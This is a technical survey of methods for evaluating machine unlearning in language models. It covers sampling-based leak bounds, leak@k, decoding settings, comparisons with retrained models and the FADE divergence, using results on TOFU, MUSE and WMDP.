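An upper bound above 10% can result from drawing too few answers rather than from a leak. At α = 0.01, the level Scholten and colleagues use, 43 draws with no leaks still give a bound slightly above 10%. With a sample that small, every question would have exceeded 10%, but 62% of them did not, so the sample must have been larger. Scholten and colleagues name 1,024 answers as their default and give no other number for this experiment. If they used the default, a bound above 10% requires about 80 leaking answers, or an observed rate near 8%,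 and the corresponding lower limit is around 6%. The leaks are therefore real in the sense that the keyword came up repeatedly on more than a third of the questions, but it is harder to say how many of those answers were guesses without a model that never read the books. The 99% confidence also applies to each question separately, not to the whole set.

The guarantee holds only for the sampling settings and the exact prompt tested. Scholten and colleagues generated all their answers with top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the setting under which "beekeeper" never appears in the Varga example. After 1,024 clean draws in that example, an evaluator could certify with 99% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.45%. That bound would be correct for p = 0.9 but too low by a factor of almost eighteen for plain sampling. Cheng, Huang and Wang, in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model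 Unlearning*, try to loosen the restriction to a single prompt by varying the wording of the questions.

### Mean plus deviation

Bounds are meant for final checks before release. For development, Scholten and colleagues propose the *expectation-deviation (ED) score*, which carries no guarantee. It is the mean of the sampled answers' leakage scores plus twice their standard deviation.

They motivate it with 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question, sampled from versions of Phi-1.5, a small language model. Gradient ascent and a preference-optimisation method had identical ROUGE scores on the greedy answer, but the spread of scores across their sampled answers was visibly different. The next table gives results for the whole 10% forget set. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction. The last column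 is Scholten and colleagues' own method, described below.

| | RMU | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent | NPO | NPO with entropy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE of the greedy answer | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mean ROUGE of sampled answers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ED score | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

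Scholten and colleagues give too much weight to the gap between the first row and the last, which they read as evidence that the models' distributions still encode the forgotten information. The sampled mean is not higher than the greedy score in any column, so the whole increase comes from adding two standard deviations, and the five methods rank in the same order in both rows. The standard deviation measures how much the word overlap varies, and overlap can vary without any leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of an answer that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". The correct genre is historical fiction, but the answer gets a ROUGE score of 0.8 because it shares so many words with the reference. A model that moved between several harmless wordings would also have a high standard deviation.

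### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues changed both parts of this measure. For TOFU they replaced word overlap with the entailment classifier, which correctly gives the fantasy answer a 0. And instead of averaging, they ask how bad the worst answer is likely to be if someone draws k of them:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Here S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of k independently sampled answers. If each score is yes or no, the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single answer leaks.

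The true p is unknown, so leak@k has to come from a sample. The obvious approach is to draw n answers, count the c that leak, and put c/n in place of p. That gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid the problem by imagining that somebody picks k of the n answers at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do that, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and C(n − c, k) of them include no leak. The estimate is

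1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A random subset of k answers from n independent ones is a set of k independent answers, so it contains no leak with probability exactly (1 − p)^k. The fraction therefore gives an unbiased estimate.

If one of four answers to the Varga question leaks and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs leave out the leaking answer, so leak@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using 1/4 for p would have given 0.44. For graded scores, Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the formula at every threshold between 0 and 1 and integrate, which is the same as averaging the highest score over all groups of k. If the four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the highest score is 0.8 in three of the pairs and 0.2 in the other three, so leak@2 is again 0.5.

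Drawing just k answers and taking the highest score is also unbiased, but noisier. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers per question. When they repeated the TOFU evaluation 25 times with new random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128.

This stability comes from averaging over 400 questions, so it doesn't apply to the estimate for a single fact. If none of the 200 answers to a question leak, the estimate is 0 for every k. But a leak rate of 1.5% is still possible at 95% confidence, and at that rate the true leak@128 would be about 0.85. Scholten and colleagues' bound is therefore safer for something like a single person's medical record.

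### How fast leakage grows

The table shows leak@k for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU's 10% forget set, under plain sampling. GradDiff is gradient difference. BLUR-NPO, an earlier method by Reisizadeh and others, treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems. NPO+ENT is NPO with Scholten and colleagues' entropy penalty. LoUK is another published unlearning method.

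| Method | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.480 | 0.602 |

Since the scores are yes or no, each number is the share of questions expected to leak at least once in k draws. With NPO, that share rises from about a fifth to about three quarters as k rises from 1 to 128. If every question leaked at the same rate of 20.6%, all of them would almost certainly leak within 128 draws, so the rates must differ widely between questions. Some leak on nearly every draw, while about a quarter don't leak in 128 draws.

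Residual memorisation can't explain all of this, since even the retrained model reaches 0.622 at k = 128. The measure is also sensitive to classifier mistakes, because taking the maximum over k answers accumulates false alarms as well as leaks. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would alone produce a leak@128 of 0.72. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because a model trained with RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, scores only 0.041 at k = 128. GPT-4o-mini, their second judge, also gave similar results to the classifier.

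On MUSE's news articles, the score is the share of the words in a short reference answer that appear in the model's answer. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, score between 0.22 and 0.29 at k = 1, well below the original model's 0.38. At k = 128, they score between 0.93 and 0.95, close to the original model's 0.97, so someone who asked 128 times would see little effect from the unlearning.

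The multiple-choice results on WMDP are harder to interpret. The RMU model's score rises with k there too, but a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in eight draws 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had the model answer in its own words, with another language model as judge, and found a similar rise. This is better evidence because a lucky guess is much less likely. The NPO model's score stayed at 26% for every k, apparently because the training had damaged the model. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and in free text it often produced gibberish.

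### Does the ranking of methods change?

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that, across almost all benchmarks and methods, the ranking of methods stays the same as k and the decoding settings change, and matches the ranking under greedy decoding. If so, a greedy test would still be useful for choosing between methods, no matter how much it understates each one's leakage.

Their data mostly support this. On TOFU, six unlearning methods rank in the same order from best to worst (BLUR-NPO, NPO, NPO+ENT, SimNPO, GradDiff, RMU) whether leak rates come from greedy answers or are averaged over sampled ones. GradDiff, NPO+ENT and NPO also keep their order at every k.

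The exception is at the top, where it matters most to someone choosing a method. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single draw and is still slightly ahead at k = 64, but by k = 128 it leaks more (0.602 against 0.552). LoUK's leaks are rarer but spread over more of the questions. The better choice therefore depends on how often people will ask. LoUK looks better for a model that a few employees consult now and then, while BLUR-NPO may be better for a public chatbot that could get the same question thousands of times.

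The summary statistic that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose would not warn a developer about this. They fit each method's results with the curve

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ)

where L_k is leak@k, and they call unlearning successful if both L₁ and γ are small. LoUK has the smaller L₁, and its γ of 0.141 is close to BLUR-NPO's 0.135, so on these two numbers it appears to be the better method overall. But the curve fits LoUK poorly. It predicts a leak@128 of 0.52, well short of the measured 0.60.

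### The effect of top-p

The leak rates above are for plain sampling (temperature 1 and p = 1). Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the tests with other settings and found that top-p matters more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at p = 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did grow at p = 1, even at temperature 0.2. In one example at temperature 0.2, an NPO model was meant to forget an author named Moshe Ben-David. The most revealing of 128 answers gave his name as Amos Golan at p = 0.2 and as Moshe Ben-David at p = 1.

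At p = 0.2, whenever the most likely token has a probability of 20% or more, the model can sample only that token. This is true of most tokens in a fluent sentence, so the setting is close to greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature instead makes less likely tokens rarer without removing them. At temperature 0.2, the model raises each probability to the fifth power, so a token half as likely as the top one becomes 32 times less likely. If those are the only two candidates, the weaker one still has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 draws. "Beekeeper" would be far rarer, at about 1 in 29,000. So the leaks at low temperature also suggest that on some questions the forgotten answer was a close second.

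A company that serves a model from its own computers could fix p at a low value. The model would leak less, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found little difference in quality between settings on the retain set. But the forgotten information would still be in the weights, and anyone who obtained them could set p back to 1.

### Making the answers less varied

If variation between answers lets the forgotten information out, one remedy is to train the variation away. Scholten and colleagues do this by adding the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities to the training objective. For probabilities q₁, q₂, … the entropy is

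H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For the Varga model's 62%, 30% and 8% it is 0.86 with natural logarithms. If training moved the probabilities to 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, it would drop to 0.11, and "beekeeper" would become sixteen times rarer. The full objective is

unlearning loss + λ_f × (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r × (entropy on the retain set)

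with λ_f positive and λ_r zero or slightly negative, so that answers to unrelated questions keep their variety. Scholten and colleagues combine this with a rule for decoding. When the average probability of the model's most likely tokens is above 0.9, the temperature drops to 0 and the model decodes greedily.

In their own tests, adding the method to NPO cut the standard deviation of the ROUGE scores from 0.06 to 0.00, which means practically every draw gave an answer with the same score. The model's general usefulness hardly suffered on two of TOFU's three forget sets. On the third, the 5% set, it fell from 0.503 to 0.469 at the strongest setting.

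Reisizadeh and colleagues found the opposite. In their table, NPO+ENT leaks more than plain NPO at every k, with scores of 0.246 against 0.206 for one draw and 0.764 against 0.745 for 128. They also object to the idea in principle, because the entropy term acts on tokens regardless of their meaning. It makes the most likely tokens even more likely, including those of the forgotten answer when that answer is still the most likely one.

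This doesn't refute the method, because they tested a rather different version of it. Their description has no temperature rule and no negative entropy term for the retain set. They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that Scholten and colleagues used and of the rate they list for NPO, so the model may simply have unlearned less. Its greedy leak rate of 25.2%, against 19.0% for NPO, also suggests this. If the entropy term had lowered entropy enough, repeated draws would have given the same answer, and leak@k would have stayed near 25% however large k became. It tripled, so the answers must still have varied a lot. The experiment shows that adding an entropy term doesn't guarantee low entropy, but it leaves open how much a model would leak if its answers really didn't vary.

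Partial model collapse (PMC), a later method by Scholten and others, comes closer to answering that. The model generates several answers to each forget-set question, a second model chooses the preferred one, and the first model is trained on it. This is repeated so that the model grows confident in answers that don't leak. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, PMC's leak@128 was 0.149, compared with 0.552 for BLUR-NPO. But its score on the retain set was 0.235, compared with 0.369 for both NPO and the original model, so the model also lost considerable knowledge it should have kept.

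## What a model that never saw the data would say

A model that never saw the forget set doesn't reach a leak rate of zero, which looks like the obvious goal for unlearning. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers to the questions in TOFU's 10% forget set, the model retrained without that set had a leak@1 of 0.169 and a leak@128 of 0.622. So for about 62% of the questions, someone who asked 128 times could expect at least one answer that counts as a leak.

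A second measurement, with a larger model and a different judge, also came out well above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge answers to the same 400 questions. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on all the authors leaked on 98.25% of the questions, and the retrained version leaked on 23.75%, or 95 questions. The instructions told GPT-4o to report a leak only if the model could not plausibly have produced the answer without having seen it. By that rule all 95 verdicts were wrong, since the retrained model did produce those answers without having seen them. GPT-4o could not detect this because a correct guess reads the same as a remembered answer.

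### Why the retrained model is sometimes right

The answers to some TOFU questions are easy to guess. When asked whether any of Adib Jarrah's works had become a film or series, the retrained Llama 3.1 correctly said no. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as in terms of gender, it correctly said that Hsiao is a member of the LGBTQ+ community, an answer the question's wording hints at.

Names are much harder to guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked the retrained model to name Moshe Ben-David from his place and date of birth, and the most revealing of 128 answers at temperature 0.2 was Amos Golan. The NPO model gave the same wrong name before a higher p produced the right one. An unlearned model's most likely answer can therefore match the guess of a model that never saw the data, even though someone who keeps asking can still get the true name.

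The retrained model may also have learned something useful from the data it kept. GPT-4 wrote all 200 TOFU author profiles, so the 180 in the retain set probably resemble the 20 in the forget set in details such as the parents' jobs. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* suggests this similarity as a cause of the retrained model's correct answers. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) similarly suggests that information leaking through GPT-4's authorship may prevent a perfect match with the retrained model. One way to test these hypotheses would be to ask the plain pretrained model the same questions, since it has seen none of the 200 profiles.

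On MUSE's real news articles, the retrained model also produced some correct details when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled it repeatedly. Its answers included the new number of bus route 666 (669), the amount of data that hackers stole from a Russian weapons-maker (100 gigabytes), and the number of jobs Vodafone would cut (11,000). The first two are plausible guesses. The third may have appeared in another article in the retain set, though Reisizadeh and colleagues don't trace it.

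Both explanations have direct evidence from a different setting. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages that the model could complete word for word when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model on the rest. It could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, which removed about 31% of the training data, the figure fell to about 1%.

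To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the passages that the new model could still complete. In every case, they found near-copies that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the passages the model could still complete were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment by removing 1,000 memorised passages from the training data of another model, OLMo-2-1B, and a significant fraction remained extractable. Near-copies are common on the web, so this explanation probably applies better to MUSE than to TOFU, which uses invented authors.

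Errors by the automatic judge could also raise the retrained model's score, since at k = 128 even rare false positives add up. This is worth checking because, in Reisizadeh and colleagues' results, the retrained model's leak rate is 8.3% with greedy decoding but 16.8% with sampling. Sensible guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because always giving the best guess succeeds more often than picking among several at random. The right answer may often be the model's second choice, or the classifier may produce more false positives on the looser text that comes from sampling. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results as a second judge, which is evidence against a fault specific to the classifier, but the two judges may share some errors.

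### Leaking less than an ignorant model

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE to reduce leak@k. It starts from a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. The model generates 20 answers to each forget-set question, the entailment classifier identifies the ones that leak, and these are added to the forget set for another five passes of unlearning. The retain set grows in a similar way, using five answers per question. Three rounds take about two hours on TOFU.

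The table compares RULE (here combined with gradient difference) and several other models with the retrained model. A positive difference means that a model leaks more than the retrained model does.

| Model | leak@1 | Difference from retrained | leak@128 | Difference from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | +0.119 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| NPO | 0.206 | +0.037 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | – | 0.622 | – |
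| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | −0.060 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | −0.120 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| PMC | 0.010 | −0.159 | 0.149 | −0.473 |
| RULE | 0.001 | −0.168 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

RULE has the lowest leak rate and kept its score on the retain set (0.397, against 0.369 for the original model), so it did very well at stopping leaks in this test. But at both values of k, its leak rate is further from the retrained model's leak rate than the original model's is.

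A model can only score this far below one that never saw the data by treating the forget-set questions differently from others. If the set included 20 yes-or-no questions, a model that had no information about the authors and guessed evenly would get all 20 wrong about once in a million attempts. A model that reliably gets them all wrong must hold some information about the right answers, even if it uses it only to avoid them. A model could also score zero by giving no real answer, which requires only recognising which questions are off limits. A retrained model has neither kind of information. The leak rate alone doesn't show whether RULE produces wrong answers or non-answers.

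RULE's test conditions on TOFU were also favourable. The method trains on the same questions and against the same classifier that Reisizadeh and colleagues use in the test, so the model learns to avoid anything the classifier flags, including false alarms. For the same reason, RULE's low TOFU score isn't evidence that the classifier is accurate. On MUSE, they trained on newly generated questions that don't overlap with the test, and leak@128 fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. That experiment also used a different score and a different underlying method, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

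A leak rate means little without the retrained model's rate beside it. A model that never saw the data would appear to leak in 16.9% of its answers, so a rate of 20.6% for an NPO model is not a clear sign of failure. A small gap doesn't show that the unlearning worked either, because two models can have the same average and be right about different things. For example, the NPO model gave Moshe Ben-David's name and the retrained model didn't. One answer like that is better evidence of residual memorisation than several correct answers to yes-or-no questions, so it makes sense to compare the models question by question as well.

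RMU shows how misleading a low rate can be. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* used GPT-4o to rewrite the TOFU questions so that they no longer named the author. One new question asks for an author from Taiwan who is prominent in leadership literature. The next table gives the percentage of answers that leaked.

| Model | Original questions | Indirect questions |
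|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Retrained | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| Gradient difference | 0.00% | 2.05% |

The RMU model leaked far less than the retrained model on the original questions, but almost as much as the original model on the indirect ones. It still had most of the knowledge and had mainly stopped answering questions that resembled its forget set.

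### What ignorance looks like

The retrained model was not trained on the data to be forgotten, and its answers follow a recognisable pattern. Cho and colleagues asked one retrained TOFU model what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living and collected its ten most likely answers. They measured the NLL of each answer under two more retrained models, trained with different random seeds, and under five unlearned models. The table converts some of these NLLs into probabilities, and its last column gives the highest probability under any of the unlearned models.

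| Answer | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Highest of five unlearned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | 6 × 10^−7 |
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% | 1 × 10^−9 |
| a dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% | 1 × 10^−7 |
| a professional photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1 × 10^−7 |
| an accountant | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 1 × 10^−6 |

The retrained models agree a little less than Cho and colleagues suggest when they describe them as consistently converging on similar answers. All three favour the dermatologist in Taipei, but model A's most likely answer, the videographer, is about 180 times less likely under model C. The ten answers together account for roughly 72% of model A's probability, 55% of model B's and 35% of model C's. These differences are still tiny compared with the gap to the unlearned models, none of which gives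 any of the ten answers a probability much above one in a million.

The unlearned models assigned their probability to other answers. In 100 draws, the gradient ascent model repeated the word "narratives" every time, and the gradient difference model produced only that or strings of "and". NPO produced rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. The most likely answer from a model trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was "My understanding doesn't cover that subject."

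The DPO model's next two answers both said the father was a civil engineer. That job isn't among the retrained model's ten most likely guesses, so it may well come from the forget set. If it does, the DPO model's distribution includes both a refusal and the fact the refusal should conceal. The two sentences have NLLs of 44 and 46 under the retrained model, although their unusual phrasing, rather than the job, may account for some of this.

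This is only one question, but *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* shows the same pattern across all 400. The paper takes the first 15 tokens of each model's answer and calculates the geometric mean of their probabilities under the retrained model. The retrained model's own answers score 0.86, and the original model's score 0.12. After unlearning, the answers score 0.05 with NPO, 0.013 with DPO, 0.006 with gradient difference and 0.0001 with RMU. All four methods moved the answers further from what a model without the data would write.

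Image models show a similar contrast. As with Van Gogh, Cho and colleagues found that when prompted with the names Monet and Picasso, retrained models produced a wrong but recognisable style, while EDiff and ESD produced pictures with hardly any style. The wrong style stayed much the same across three retrained models with different seeds.

The retrained models may be consistent partly because they share a starting point before fine-tuning. All three image models presumably start from the same version of Stable Diffusion, which already has associations with the name Van Gogh, and the seeds affect only the later training. Cho and colleagues don't separate the effect of this shared starting point from the effect of fine-tuning. The outputs of models retrained from scratch might differ more.

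### How silence can reveal what was removed

An outsider can notice when a model stops answering questions on one subject. Someone who tries fifty painters' names and gets a distinct style for each except Van Gogh can probably tell what the developer erased. Cho and colleagues call this the *Streisand effect*, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) had already used the term for large differences from a retrained model that expose the forgotten samples through unusual behaviour. A made-up answer about a dermatologist in Taipei would reveal much less, because the model makes up similar things about people who were never in its training data.

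Unlearning can be detected even when a model doesn't obviously go silent. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell whether a language model had undergone unlearning. The classifier could use the model's written answers or its internal signals, and it reached over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. Larger models were easier to detect. The experiments used RMU and NPO, with WMDP questions as the forgotten subject and general-knowledge questions as the unrelated one. Chen and colleagues also found that output statistics can identify whether a given question belongs to the forget set. Because their classifier learned to separate unlearned models from original ones, its accuracy doesn't directly measure how far unlearned models are from retrained ones.

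The privacy risk in unlearning comes from someone finding out which data a company removed. Knowing only that a model has undergone unlearning is fairly harmless, since the company may say so openly. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy in tests on 258 models and four unlearning methods. They point out that this can work even when nobody can retrieve the forgotten knowledge, so a model might still reveal whose records the developer deleted.

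One objection is that a developer may want the model to stay silent. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* argues that preventing leaks is a more practical aim than matching a retrained model. Its method, CURE, leaves the model unchanged, checks each answer against the forget set and rewrites it if it leaks, which reduced the leak rate on the original questions to 2.25%. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Their retrained models could still complete passages that were no longer in their training data, so even perfect unlearning may not keep a text from ever appearing.

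The harm done by refusing to answer depends on whether the subject of the deletion is a secret. A developer who removes instructions for making a pathogen can refuse all such questions and announce the policy, since the refusal reveals nothing about anyone. Refusing may also be kinder to a real person than confidently making up their father's job. But if the model refuses only questions about people who asked for deletion, an outsider with a list of names can work out who asked. The developer could avoid this by making the model refuse the same kind of question about everyone, but users would then lose useful answers about people who never objected.

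## Measuring the distance between two models' outputs

An evaluator who has a retrained model can compare its answers with the unlearned model's as a whole, without deciding which ones count as leaks. Cho and colleagues designed FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) for this purpose. Both models generate answers to the same question, and each model then scores its own answers and the other's:

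FADE = E_retrained[NLL_unlearned(x) − NLL_retrained(x)] + E_unlearned[NLL_retrained(x) − NLL_unlearned(x)]

Here E_retrained is the average over answers x that the retrained model generates, and E_unlearned is the same for the unlearned model. A difference between two NLLs is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the formula is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The sum is 0 only if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it has no upper limit. Cong and colleagues also used a KL divergence, but theirs compares truth ratios on prepared sentences, while FADE compares the models' output distributions.

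To see how the sum works in the Varga example, suppose a retrained model gives the job of the novelist's mother as teacher, nurse or beekeeper, with the probabilities in this table.

| Answer | Retrained | Unlearned | Adds to the retrained-side average | Adds to the unlearned-side average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 60% | 62% | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| nurse | 38% | 30% | 0.090 | −0.071 |
| beekeeper | 2% | 8% | −0.028 | 0.111 |
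| Total | | | 0.042 | 0.060 |

FADE is about 0.10, and roughly four fifths of it comes from "beekeeper", even though "nurse" has the larger gap in percentage points. This is because logarithms measure ratios, and the unlearned model is four times as likely as the other model to output "beekeeper".

### Why the comparison runs both ways

Either average alone can miss a serious difference. Suppose the retrained model outputs "beekeeper" once in a million answers, while the unlearned model outputs it in 8% of answers and otherwise matches the retrained model. The retrained-side average is only 0.08, because the retrained model almost never outputs "beekeeper". The unlearned-side average is 0.83, and it would keep growing if the retrained model's probability of "beekeeper" fell further.

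In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) warn that an unlearned model can have a small retrained-side divergence and still put noticeable probability on the text where the forget set is concentrated. They therefore add a second measure, the average difference between the two models' probabilities on text from the forget distribution. They regard both quantities as impossible to compute for a language model because the averages run over too many possible inputs. FADE avoids part of this problem by using a fixed list of questions and sampling the answers.

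The unlearned-side average has the opposite weakness. For example, an unlearned model might output "teacher" 99.8% of the time and split the rest evenly. Compared with the 60/38/2 retrained model from the table, its unlearned-side average is just 0.5, because its usual answer is also common for the retrained model. The retrained-side average is 2.0, because the unlearned model has almost stopped outputting "nurse". Catching leaks and missing answers therefore requires both averages.

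### Estimating the averages from 100 answers

Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers to each question from each model. For TOFU's 10% forget set, that makes 80,000 answers, and both models score each one. One of the retrained model's answers is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is "a dietitian". This answer has an NLL of 3.4 under the retrained model and 16.1 under the model trained with DPO to refuse, so it is about 330,000 times less likely under the DPO model. If it appears once in the 100 draws, the difference of 12.7 adds 0.127 to the retrained-side average.

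A sampled average can be too high or too low, and it can even be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. With the Varga probabilities, 100 draws from the retrained model would give a negative estimate about one time in twenty, when "beekeeper" came up too often. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe this as a well-known problem with the standard estimator, which is correct on average but varies a lot.

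At each position in a sampled answer, the usual estimator takes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the one token drawn. Amini and colleagues instead use the probabilities the models have already computed for every possible next token, and take the exact divergence between them. The estimate is still correct on average, its variance never increases, and it can't go below zero. In the Varga example, where only the last token varies, a single sampled answer would give exactly 0.042.

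Cho and colleagues instead take the absolute value of each average before adding them. This stops a negative estimate from cancelling a positive one, but makes scores slightly too high when the models are nearly identical. This bias hardly matters for the TOFU comparisons, since the gaps are much larger than the noise. They report that scores varied little between random seeds, except for models that had moved far from the retrained one.

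A separate problem is that FADE scores for collapsed models may be quite inaccurate. In all 100 draws, the gradient ascent model answered the question about Hsiao's father by repeating "narratives", so the probability of that output must be close to 1 and its NLL close to 0. Cho and colleagues list an NLL of 100.5, which would mean a probability of about 1 in 10^44. This could be because they cut the answer off at a maximum length and then scored an end-of-text token that the model would almost never produce. The retrained model's NLL for the same output is 152, so the difference could be anywhere from 51.5 to 152. Even the smallest difference in that range is far too large to change the verdict on gradient ascent.

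### How far apart two retrained models are

Models retrained with different random seeds also differ from each other. Cho and colleagues retrain the model with three seeds and use the FADE between the resulting models as the lowest score that an unlearned model could reasonably reach.

The next table shows why a floor is necessary. It compares retrained model A with other models on model A's ten most likely answers about Hsiao's father. The last column is the average NLL gap, weighted by how often model A gives each answer.

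| Compared with retrained model A | Gap for "a dietitian" | Average gap over the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model B | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Retrained model C | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 162.6 | 182 |
| Gradient difference | 1,405 | 1,540 |
| Gradient ascent | 1,733 | 1,890 |

Retrained model C has a gap of 7.2 for "a dietitian", so an ordinary change of seed could account for more than half of DPO's gap for that answer. The average over the ten answers separates the models better. Choosing the answers model A is most likely to give makes every other model look further away than it is, but this applies to models B and C as well.

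Among the unlearned model's outputs, DPO's refusal to answer has an NLL of 9.9 under the DPO model and 72.0 under the retrained one, a gap of 62.1. Its two civil-engineer answers, which may come from the forget set, each have a gap of about 33. FADE therefore penalises the refusal almost twice as heavily as either possible leak.

The floor covers only differences caused by the seed. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* found that changing the batch size or the number of training steps also makes retrained models distinguishable. For this reason, Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, recommends a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Models retrained with other settings pass this test. Of the unlearning methods that Ribero and co-workers tried, only training on random labels passed, while fine-tuning,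 pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed. Ribero notes that they tested simplified versions of the methods.

A model can pass the relative test and still have a poor FADE score. Cho and colleagues compare the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model with the original model's distance from it. If unlearning makes a model produce gibberish, it may end up far from the retrained model and even further from the original. It would then pass the relative test, but its FADE would be worse than before unlearning.

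### Results on TOFU

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors for five epochs and then unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of them with each of five methods. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They repeated each run with three seeds and measured FADE after every epoch of unlearning.

No method came near the floor on any of the three forget sets. DPO and NPO often levelled off well above it, and models trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. The methods looked much more successful when judged by forget quality, which rose considerably on the 1% set. On the 10% set, it was nearly perfect for inverted hinge loss, whose model answered with strings of "the".

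The results after each epoch partly address the concern that the training was too strong, because they include models at earlier stages of unlearning. Cho and colleagues also varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, using 4, 8 and 16 as well as the main setting of 32. A lower rank leaves fewer parameters to train and so limits how the model can change. Forget quality improved considerably for most methods across these settings too, so the improvement doesn't depend on one choice of rank. However, they kept the learning rate at 10^−4 throughout the main experiment, and a lower rate might have given different results.

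Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, produced 234 unlearned models from three systems that answer multiple-choice questions about images, using six methods at three learning rates. They compared each one with a retrained model using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. This divergence can't exceed 0.69 (with natural logarithms), so a few collapsed answers can't dominate the result as they can with FADE.

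Models that gave fewer correct answers on the forget set tended to be further from the retrained model. The rank correlations between forget accuracy and divergence ranged from −0.44 to −0.80 across five combinations of system and benchmark, although one of the five could be due to chance. The pattern persisted after Khan and colleagues removed the 64 models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen below 70%. This independently supports Cho and colleagues, since it uses different models and a different divergence. But it covers only the choice of an answer letter, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for free text.

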